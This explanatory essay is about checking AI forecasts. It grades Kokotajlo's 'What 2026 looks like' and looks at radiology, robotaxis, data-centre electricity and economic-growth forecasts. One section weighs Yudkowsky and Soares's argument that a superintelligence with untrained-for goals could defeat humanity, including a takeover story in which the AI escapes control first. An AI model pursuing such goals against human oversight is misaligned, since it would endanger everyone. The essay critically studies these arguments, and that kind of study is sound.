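Engineers face the same problem when they add several protections against an accident. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a set of techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If ten of these techniques fail independently, the chance that all fail together is one in ten billion. But if there is a 1% chance that one flaw defeats all ten, the set is about as likely to fail as the single technique.

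### Kokotajlo's essay about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 based on it, and continued this way to 2026. Read literally, the story is a very long chain of guesses, and Kokotajlo said he expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

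In the story, AI matches human experts by 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. To do this, developers put a language model inside a larger system and train the whole system by reinforcement learning. They then train bigger models on more games, and in 2026 the same technology produces AI assistants that can do paid work.

AI agents that could browse the web and work for long periods did arrive in 2025, but developers had trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research rather than on games. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, interviewed Kokotajlo about the essay, and Kokotajlo called his own account of the training "totally wrong". An AI called Cicero had played Diplomacy well in 2022, but its methods were less general than Kokotajlo had imagined.

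The forecast probably held up because other training tasks could replace games. People in 2021 already wanted assistants that could shop and build websites for them, so developers had a reason to keep trying. Coding problems, which a program can score, turned out to suit reinforcement learning better than Diplomacy did. Language models and reinforcement learning were harder to replace, since both the imagined route and the real one needed them. Kokotajlo also says he was somewhat lucky to get the years right.

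His forecasts about propaganda did much worse. In the essay, Russia and others use language models to produce far more of it, political campaigns train models to shift opinions, neural networks censor social media, and chatbots nudge users towards approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payment systems.

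Governments, campaigns and technology companies could each have produced AI propaganda, but all three routes depended on organisations wanting to use AI this way and on AI changing people's minds. The separate internets depended on even more conditions. Technology companies had to keep favouring one side, the other side had to leave and build its own services, and most people had to stay inside one territory.

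Kokotajlo now thinks companies stopped using their moderation policies to influence politics once this became unfashionable, and some switched to supporting Donald Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but plenty of left-wing users stayed. Collier adds that people rarely change their core political beliefs, and developers have found it hard to train models away from views that are common in their training text.

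We can be less sure that the propaganda forecast failed than that the forecast of separate internets did. Kokotajlo points out that the people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so the effect could be large without outsiders knowing. One reader of the interview argued that the forecast had come true, counting flattering chatbots and automatic removal of posts, but this widens the prediction after the fact. People can add extra ways for almost any forecast to come true, so it is better to fix the resolution criteria first.

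Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024. He expected the industry to have built many new factories by then, partly with the help of AI that designed chips. According to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), seven new factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Weaker demand could also have ended the shortage, but demand kept growing.

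Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo disagreed, noting that he had correctly expected self-driving cars to be slow and had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. His reply is fair but limited, because supply could catch up only if new chip factories opened on time, and nothing else could replace them.

The same evaluation graded 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. It marked 19 as right, 9 as ambiguous or partly right, and 7 as wrong. The technical claims seemed more accurate than those about society. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. People also remember the essay because so much of it came true, so we can't use it to estimate how often such stories succeed. But it is unusually good for judging outcomes and routes separately. Kokotajlo wrote down his incorrect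 route to agents four years in advance, so he couldn't have adjusted it in hindsight.

### Easy calls and hard calls

The predictability of outcomes is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call a prediction an *easy call* if almost every path leads to the same result, and a *hard call* if the result depends on the path. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Your lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even though nobody can predict the winning numbers, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can track its molecules.

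Their main comparison for AI is chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, explains that they can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program, because they would have to play as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will beat them.

Superintelligence here means AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task. The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They think it is hard to predict which weapons it would use or whether there would be one such AI or many, but easy to predict that it could defeat humanity and that humanity would not survive. They write that the many ways the future could go "all lead to the same place".

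The chess comparison supports only part of this. We know Stockfish aims to win because its programmers gave it that goal. Even if we can predict that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, we can't infer from that what it would want. Quirk accepts that it could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to. Quirk would still stop development because the danger is so great.

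In a separate argument, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI through training and don't design its motives, so they can't be sure which motives result. Few of the goals that could result would be best served by keeping people alive. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer with the example of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. Most of the conceivable motives for doing so may be unkind, but nobody concludes that the cookies are probably poisoned. Motives aren't drawn at random from everything conceivable, and neither are the goals that training produces.

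There is no record for checking predictions about a superintelligence's goals. People can predict that ice will melt because they have watched it happen countless times, and that a lottery ticket will probably lose because they know how many tickets there are. For superintelligence, the only evidence that a prediction is easy is that it seems easy to the person making it.

Quirk searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the phrase "easy call" and listed a dozen uses. Most of those with known outcomes concern chess, lottery tickets or predicting protein shapes, and the two knew the answers when they chose them. The list therefore can't show how often calls that seem easy beforehand come true. To their credit, they include one that failed. In 1972 it would have been an easy call that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she survived.

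*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects predictions by Yudkowsky that look overconfident, but its author admits to deliberately picking bad ones. A fair test would need a list of easy predictions written down in advance, and would count both those that came true and those that didn't.

### A premise that the routes share

In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier argues that the book's conclusion depends on AI improving very suddenly. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from their failures with weaker AI, and they get more than one attempt at making it safe. She complains that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend the premise that progress will be sudden.

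*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the argument doesn't need it. In the book's own takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. Gradual progress may give people useful practice with AIs too weak to take over, but not experience with one that could. The reply compares this to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers can learn a lot from earlier spaceflights but still get only one chance.

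Collier then accepted that her wording had been too extreme. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she maintained that the book's argument still depends on a radical break between the first general AI and the systems before it. Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize works on automating jobs, make a similar objection. They expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They cite language models' improvement at following instructions as evidence that developers can fix problems as they appear.

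The reply is right that sudden progress is not essential. It is harder to remove the premise that lessons from weaker AI will not be enough to make the first truly dangerous AI safe. Current models' good behaviour is limited evidence against this premise, because an AI that can't take over has little reason to try. Someone who gives the premise a 30% chance can't give extinction by misaligned AI more than 30%, however many ways a superintelligence could win.

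### Counting too many routes

Multiplying cautious guesses for the stages of a chain can make a likely event look improbable, as it did with Trump's nomination. The *reverse multiple-stage error* overstates an event's probability by giving too high a chance to each of the many routes to it. If an outcome has ten independent routes with a 2% chance each, its total probability is about 18%. A forecaster who gives every route 10%, thinking that modest, will get about 65%.

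The two errors are versions of the same mistake. All ten routes must fail for the outcome not to happen, and this forecaster gave each failure a 90% chance when it should have been 98%. Treating related routes as independent, or counting one route twice under different names, raises the estimate for the outcome even further.

People rarely write out the sum. They more often list some routes and call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one route would be enough. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* describes an imaginary prosecutor who offers three motives for a murder: hiding a theft, jealousy, and revenge for a blocked promotion. Any one motive would be enough, but all three require that the defendant was at the scene.

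In the same essay, Yudkowsky gives three arguments for explosive AI progress and calls them partly disjunctive. One is that computers will do the research that improves computers. Another is that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains but are far more powerful. The last is that humans have only four times a chimpanzee's brain volume, while an AI might suddenly gain a thousand times as much computing power. The last two both rely on the comparison with chimpanzees, so both are weaker if a commenter's objection is right. The commenter suggested that intelligence may not rise along a smooth curve, and said that bottlenose dolphins have twice the brain volume of normal dolphins without being massively more powerful.

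Optimists can make the same error. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways for humanity to survive: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. As *What are the odds?* (2025) explains, they judge each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. The risk of destruction is then about 6% if each has a 50% chance, but 66% if each has a 10% chance, so counting the stories tells us very little about the risk.

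### Removing one cause at a time

To test whether an outcome has several routes, a forecaster can imagine that one cause is missing and ask whether the outcome would still happen. The forecaster should account for how the rest of the world would react. If one AI developer closed, for example, its researchers and customers would move to other developers.

This test can mislead on its own, as the three routes from the start of the section show:

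| | All three routes | One route removed | Prerequisite removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent routes | 87.5% | 75% | No shared prerequisite |
| Routes with a shared prerequisite | 59.7% | 58.3% | 0% |

Removing a single route hardly affects a set of routes that share a prerequisite, so the set looks more robust than a set of independent routes. The forecaster therefore also has to look for something that would remove all the routes at once. A good way to do this is to imagine a news report from after the predicted date saying that every route failed, and to write the most likely explanation. Someone who doubts the prediction will usually write a better explanation.

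The prediction that models will score higher on software tasks in 2027 could come true by several routes. It doesn't depend on any single developer, and probably not on any single training method. It would fail if models had already reached the maximum score on the test, or if a halt on development bound every developer, but both are fairly easy to watch for.

Kokotajlo's forecast of agents would have passed the first step in 2021, because developers could build agents without using games. The second step would have identified language models as something every route depended on, since all of them would probably have been blocked if language models had stopped improving early. His forecast of separate internets fails the first step, because if technology companies had not kept taking sides, the side they opposed would have had much less reason to leave.

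In the previous section's invented figures, AI has a 6% chance of cutting the number of lawyers at law firms by a tenth. If a slump in demand has an independent 5% chance of doing the same, the chance that at least one of them does is about 11%. Removing either cause roughly halves that probability, and a boom in legal work could prevent the cut by either route. This calculation also treats each route as all or nothing, so it misses the case in which AI and a slump each cut the number by 5%.

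## Checking the step from what AI can do to how it is used

In the chain for law firms, most of the doubt was about the steps after the first one, capability. Real forecasts have also often failed at these later steps, because of problems with reliability, cost, liability for mistakes, regulation, fitting AI into an organisation, or demand.

### Radiologists

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said at a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

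The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates this prediction, which was about accuracy, from the advice. The advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once machines were more accurate, which requires several more steps in the reasoning.

AI models quickly became accurate at reading scans in tests, but making them reliable was harder. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises Mousa's figures, reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at a different hospital. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford points out in Smithsonian Magazine that even a model that beats a skilled radiologist on average will make some mistakes that no human would.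 Somebody then has to check every result to find the few bad ones, which can use up much of the time saved. Some insurers also refuse to cover AI's mistakes, so a hospital has good reason to want a doctor to sign the report.

Regulators did not hold back tools that assist radiologists. The US market had only 25 AI radiology products in 2016, and Issue Number One (2026) counts 253 new approvals in the last year. But approval doesn't allow a hospital to replace the radiologist with the tool, and only about half of American radiologists use AI.

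Hinton's advice also overlooked most of a radiologist's job. Radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images. Even if AI did all of that instantly and perfectly, the same workload would still need 64% of the radiologists, and the workload has grown as the population has aged. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that US employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton now accepts that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and misjudged the speed, but maintains that he was right about the direction.

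He may have a point about the direction. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) contrasts the Mayo Clinic, whose radiology staff grew by 55% in a decade, with iKang, a Chinese chain of more than 150 health-check branches. iKang, which reads 7–8 million images a year, gave the first reading to AI and cut its number of radiologists. In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for software that can report on normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's direct review (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could replace a great many radiologists now, but the AuntMinnie article that quotes him, *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, disagrees.

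iKang and Vara both deal with screening, where most of the people are healthy and reading images is a large part of the work. Someone who concludes from Hinton's mistake that radiologists' jobs are safe is making a new forecast, and the evidence from screening already counts against it.

### Driverless cars

Many of the boldest predictions about when driverless cars would arrive came from the companies building them. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a licence when he became old enough to drive in four and a half years. In 2016 Ford promised large numbers of cars without steering wheels for ride services in 2021. John Zimmer, a founder of the ride company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million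 robotaxis on the road the next year.

Prototypes could already handle most ordinary driving, so the capability looked close. Reliability was the link that failed to arrive on time, because a car without a driver also has to cope with very rare events. Suppose that some kind of crash happens $r$ times per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5% when

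$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Americans have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles they drive. A company would need its self-driving cars to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that they are no worse. Less serious crashes give earlier evidence, but they are still too rare for a few impressive demonstrations to be much evidence of safety.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. In 2023, California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up the robotaxi business. Ford had already abandoned its own project.

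By September 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, offered driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet add up to at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest markets (Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). In California alone, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

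Whether the old forecasts failed depends on their wording. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so "driverless taxis by 2020" came true in the narrowest sense. Zimmer's forecast of "most rides" and Musk's forecast of "a million" were badly wrong, and six years later Waymo's fleet is still less than 1% of the size Musk predicted.

The links are easier to judge today. Cost is one of the weaker ones, because Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so each paid mile requires almost two miles of driving. But Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a car. A forecast that Waymo will give more rides in 2027 than in 2026 mostly depends on the company doing more of what it already does, under permits it already has. The main danger is that one terrible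 accident could lead regulators in many cities to act at once.

### Electricity for computing

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in Forbes that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. They estimated that it already used 13%, including 8% for the internet. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article with replies from energy researchers.

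The starting figures were wrong. Huber and Mills gave a typical PC and its accessories 1,000 watts and 12 hours of use a week, and concluded that it used about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Their own numbers come to only 624:

$$1\text{ kW} \times 12\text{ hours} \times 52\text{ weeks} = 624\text{ kWh}$$

They did say that business users were probably online for longer. But a PC and monitor actually drew about 150 watts, or 94 kilowatt-hours over the same hours. The researchers who replied also said that the article's figure for business PCs was twice the true number.

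Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the power used to manufacture it. He found errors in Mills's estimates by factors of four to 25, all in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out. He noted that Mills's sponsor was an offshoot of a coal association.

The wrong starting point changed how plausible the forecast looked. If total demand grew by 3% a year, as Huber and Mills said it was, a sector with a 13% share would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach half of demand in ten years. A sector starting with a 3% share would have to grow by about 36% a year.

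The internet spread as they had expected, but they were wrong that more computing would require much more electricity, because the machines became more efficient. National totals already suggested this at the time. Electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by only 2.1% a year since, although internet use had soared. Even in 2024, after the first wave of AI investment, data centres used just 4.7% of US electricity, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026).

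Their reference forecast for 2030 is 11.8%, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. That might sound like 1999 again, but the starting point now comes from records of equipment that manufacturers have shipped, and the growth already shows up in the estimates of electricity use. Many of the sites also physically exist. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, builds its scenarios from individual projects, as EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) explains:

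| Scenario | Sites under construction that open by 2030 | Advanced plans | Early plans | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The low scenario requires very little beyond builders finishing what they have started, and it still roughly doubles today's share. An increase is therefore very likely, and a doubling nearly as likely. The high scenario requires every advanced plan to succeed, along with many early-stage ones.

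Smith and colleagues started from chip shipments and EPRI from building projects, so their rough agreement is better evidence than agreement between two forecasts from the same data. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because a slump in AI spending would reduce both shipments and building projects. Smith and colleagues also left out sudden changes in regulation, supply chains or power availability. They warn that shipment forecasts become especially uncertain beyond the six months to two years that existing orders cover. Some recent forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 are as much as half the earlier ones, partly because each chip has become larger and uses more power.

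Data centre construction schedules also slip. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) finds that only about 72% of data centres due within four quarters have opened on time. The bank expects 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and 50% of that scheduled over the next two years. Sightline Climate (2026) counted at least 16 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction in March.

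Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reply that two large companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts, and that most of the "delayed" projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells competing forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute. But they are right to distinguish announcements from real projects. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, almost five times the state's record demand.

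Koomey's check against national totals is worth repeating. The US energy agency expects electricity generation to grow by 1.2% in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027*, 2026), or about 53 terawatt-hours. Smith and colleagues' figures imply that data centres alone will add an average of 68 terawatt-hours of demand a year from 2024 to 2028. Goldman Sachs' figures, read as year-end levels, imply about 150 in 2027. On-site generators that the agency's total leaves out could explain part of the gap. Otherwise, either the agency's forecast is too low or the data-centre forecasts are too high.

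Forecasts beyond 2030 are much more fragile. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has multiplied its 2035 forecast by about 2.5 in 15 months. Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase came from projects entering the pipeline rather than from construction. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk.

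### Chatbots and personal agents

Unlike the AI in these cases, chatbots spread quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four years more than a billion people were using AI. Few of the usual obstacles to adoption remained. People already had phones and internet connections, a basic version was free, and nobody needed a regulator's approval or an employer's cooperation. Users could also check the answers themselves, and usually lost little if an answer was wrong.

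Personal agents, which act on a user's behalf, have also gained users quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half. That is between 2% and 3% of the population. But opening an account is easier than relying on an agent. Reliability and liability matter again once an agent can send email and spend money, so the early growth of chatbots is a poor guide to how much people will let agents do.

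### How fast AI will spread through the economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations, safety requirements and institutions change slowly. In a presentation of the argument, Narayanan separates four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products built on it, their early adoption, and people's later adaptation to them. A language model belongs to the first stage and an AI code editor to the second, so testing the model doesn't show whether the editor is useful.

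*AI as Normal Technology* uses electrification as its main analogy, according to another summary of the paper. Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In a later guide that daily.dev summarises, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can get access to an AI tool instantly and still take a long time to integrate it.

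People who expect faster change reply that a capable agent, unlike a motor, might redesign the factory itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would get a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a firm much like a new employee and uses the same software and messages. Firms would need little reorganisation to use such an agent. It could also write the software that connects it to old systems, and new firms built around agents could take customers from firms slow to change.

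Adoption data support each side on different points. AI use has spread widely, reaching a billion users in four years, far faster than electrification, but it is not yet deep: people used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. That figure predates most of today's agents, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do about the barriers.

Robotaxis are a better test in one respect, because a driverless car is already a drop-in worker. It uses ordinary roads, and passengers call it with an app, much as they would a human driver. Despite this easy integration, Waymo took six years to expand from its first public driverless service to 14 cities. It had to prove that the cars were safe, get permission and add vehicles. A more capable AI driver would only partly remove these barriers.

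Software is the strongest example of AI being used soon after it becomes capable. Anthropic's staff now merge eight times as much code per day as they did a few years ago. They have no regulator to satisfy, and automated tests catch many of the mistakes. But an AI company is about the easiest place to introduce AI.

A forecaster should ask which barrier is slowing a particular use of AI. AI agents can plausibly reduce the cost of integration and staff training, but they can't sign off on a patient's diagnosis or lay a gas pipeline. AI seems likely to spread slowly in heavily regulated and physical work, but not where individuals can adopt tools on their own. Ordinary office work falls between these, and the data don't yet show how quickly AI will spread there.

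Both sides could also explain away almost any result. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that rapid adoption only shows that people have access to the agents, and their opponents could blame slow adoption on agents that weren't capable enough yet. A fairer test would fix a measure in advance, such as the share of office tasks that agents complete without a person reviewing each one. If agents remove the barriers, that share should rise soon after better models appear, even in firms that have not reorganised.

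### Signs of a firm deployment forecast

One way to check a forecast of wide use is to ask who would lose money if it failed. A company can request a grid connection for a data centre at little cost, and developers often apply in several regions and build in only one. Texas now requires proof that the developer controls the site and a study fee of at least $100,000, and speculative requests have begun to slow. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes similar rules elsewhere that require developers to show progress or commit money before their requests can advance.

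A signed contract is stronger evidence than an announcement, but it covers only the steps the parties control. Oracle's planned data-centre campus in New Mexico depended on a gas pipeline with a contractual start date of August 2026. The state refused a route across its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029.

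Construction is harder to fake, and satellite images can confirm it. A typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, so a site with no permits today is unlikely to open within a year. Forecasters should still adjust for past delays. In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues also advise against treating a site's announced capacity as its near-term demand, because new sites take time to fill up.

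The exact wording of a permission matters. Vara's certificate allows its software to report on some scans without a radiologist. By contrast, in June 2026 the US regulator gave a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up a review but doesn't approve the product (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026).

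Paying users are the best sign of demand, especially if they keep paying after a trial. Waymo has paying users, permits and cars on the road. A free account is much weaker evidence, and so is a pilot project that an employer can drop without changing anything else.

Few of these signs, such as orders or building projects, are much help in predicting use more than about five years ahead. They also have to be evidence for the specific step being checked. Law firms already pay for AI, which supports a forecast that they will use it but is only weak evidence that they will employ a tenth fewer lawyers by 2030. Better evidence for that would be firms cutting the number of graduates they hire for 2028, since they make those decisions well before the national figures change.

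## Testing forecasts of growth and jobs

Law firms are one small industry. For AI to change national output or employment, the same steps have to succeed in many industries, and the savings have to be large enough to show in national statistics. Forecasts in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) range from an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year over the next decade to an extra 30. An extra 0.1 points a year would make the economy 1% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, while growth of 30% a year would make it almost 14 times its current size.

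### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated AI's effect on *total factor productivity* (TFP), which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that the economy-wide gain equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving in that share. If AI cut costs by 10% in a tenth of the economy, TFP would rise by about 1%.

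Acemoglu's April 2024 version multiplies four factors. Cunningham (2025) reports the first three values in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, and the fourth follows from those three and the total.

| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | 1.24% |
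| Labour's share of output | about 57% | 0.71% |

The last factor is needed because the 27% saving applies only to wages, and part of the cost of any product is for buildings and machines. The total is 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. A later version lowers it to 0.66%. Acemoglu also argues that the savings probably come from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and allowing for harder ones brings the total below 0.53%.

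The second factor looks the most fragile, because it depends on the price and quality of AI over a decade. If firms could profitably automate every exposed task, the total would rise to 3.1%. Some evidence already suggests that the estimate of affected tasks was too low. At the end of 2025, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks, more than the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected it to affect within ten years. The two figures measure different things, though, since someone can use AI for a task without saving a quarter of its cost.

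Two other modest forecasts share his inputs. According to Cunningham's summaries, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which projects that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035, also assumes that firms will automate 23% of exposed tasks. An International Monetary Fund study of Europe uses both the 23% and the 27% and finds a gain of about 1% over five years. If the 23% is wrong, all three forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

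### The same formula with a larger result

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) apply Acemoglu's formula using their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, nearly ten times his.

A gain of 0.68 percentage points a year is about 6.8% over a decade. With Acemoglu's cost saving and labour share, AI would have to affect about 44% of all tasks to produce that gain. He counts only 20% of tasks as exposed, so even full adoption couldn't explain the gap. The exposed share must also be larger, unless the saving on each task is far bigger.

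Karger and colleagues give much the same explanation for the difference. They say Aghion and Bunel started from an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with supporting software, and that the result depends on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. So the tenfold gap comes mainly from the first two rows of the table. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that the same framework gives 0.7 to 1.8 points a year with inputs from Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models.

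Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that needs no task data. If AI raises productivity as digital technology did in the United States around 2000, annual productivity growth rises by 0.8 percentage points. If it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, growth rises by 1.3 points. These figures are base rates from two successful technologies, so they assume that AI will be similarly successful. They also assume that the boom starts in 2024, whereas electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity.

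Acemoglu's formula counts savings on existing tasks but omits the discoveries that AI might help people make, which might matter more than any factor it includes. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important channel, since even a moderate shift towards AI-based research could double productivity growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI's possible effects with those of older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity once, and its effect on growth faded when everybody had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects because they led to further inventions. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate if AI's effects resemble those of the light bulb.

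### A survey with three scenarios

Most of these forecasts combine a guess about AI with a guess about the economy. Karger and colleagues separated the two by asking people for conditional forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

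- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios concern only what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents had to judge for themselves how widely anyone would use it. The economists' median forecasts were:

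| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects annual growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s. The United States last grew that fast over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. Growth of 3.5% rather than 2.5% would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger. The economists' 80% range for this rapid scenario runs from 1.0% to 7.0%. The median forecast was 5.3% among AI experts and 4.0% among superforecasters.

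The economists mostly explained their caution by pointing to the slow adoption of earlier technologies, along with an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some also worried that rapid progress could reduce growth by causing unrest or driving people out of work.

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 121 ended up in the final sample. Only two of the economists came from the well-known group the researchers had tried to recruit. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which corrects for some differences between those who replied and those who didn't, but can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who replied. They acknowledge that the questionnaire's charts of past growth may have kept people's forecasts too close to historical rates.

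Opinions about AI were changing while the survey ran. Another expert panel answered a shorter version in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey (the 14% above is an average). Some of the gap may come from differences between the panels. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a New York Times article from that spring describing economists' earlier scepticism about AI as "bordering on dismissiveness".

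### Checking that the forecasts fit together

A conditional forecast can look sensible on its own and still contradict the forecaster's other answers. If the three scenarios cover every possibility, the overall average for an outcome $Y$ must be

$$E[Y] = \sum_s P(s)\,E[Y \mid s]$$

where $s$ is the scenario. For growth in 2025–2029, the economists' figures give

$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.5$$

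which matches their forecast without an assumption. For 2045–2049 the sum is 2.6%, against a stated 2.5%. Participation comes to 60.8% in 2030, against 61.0%.
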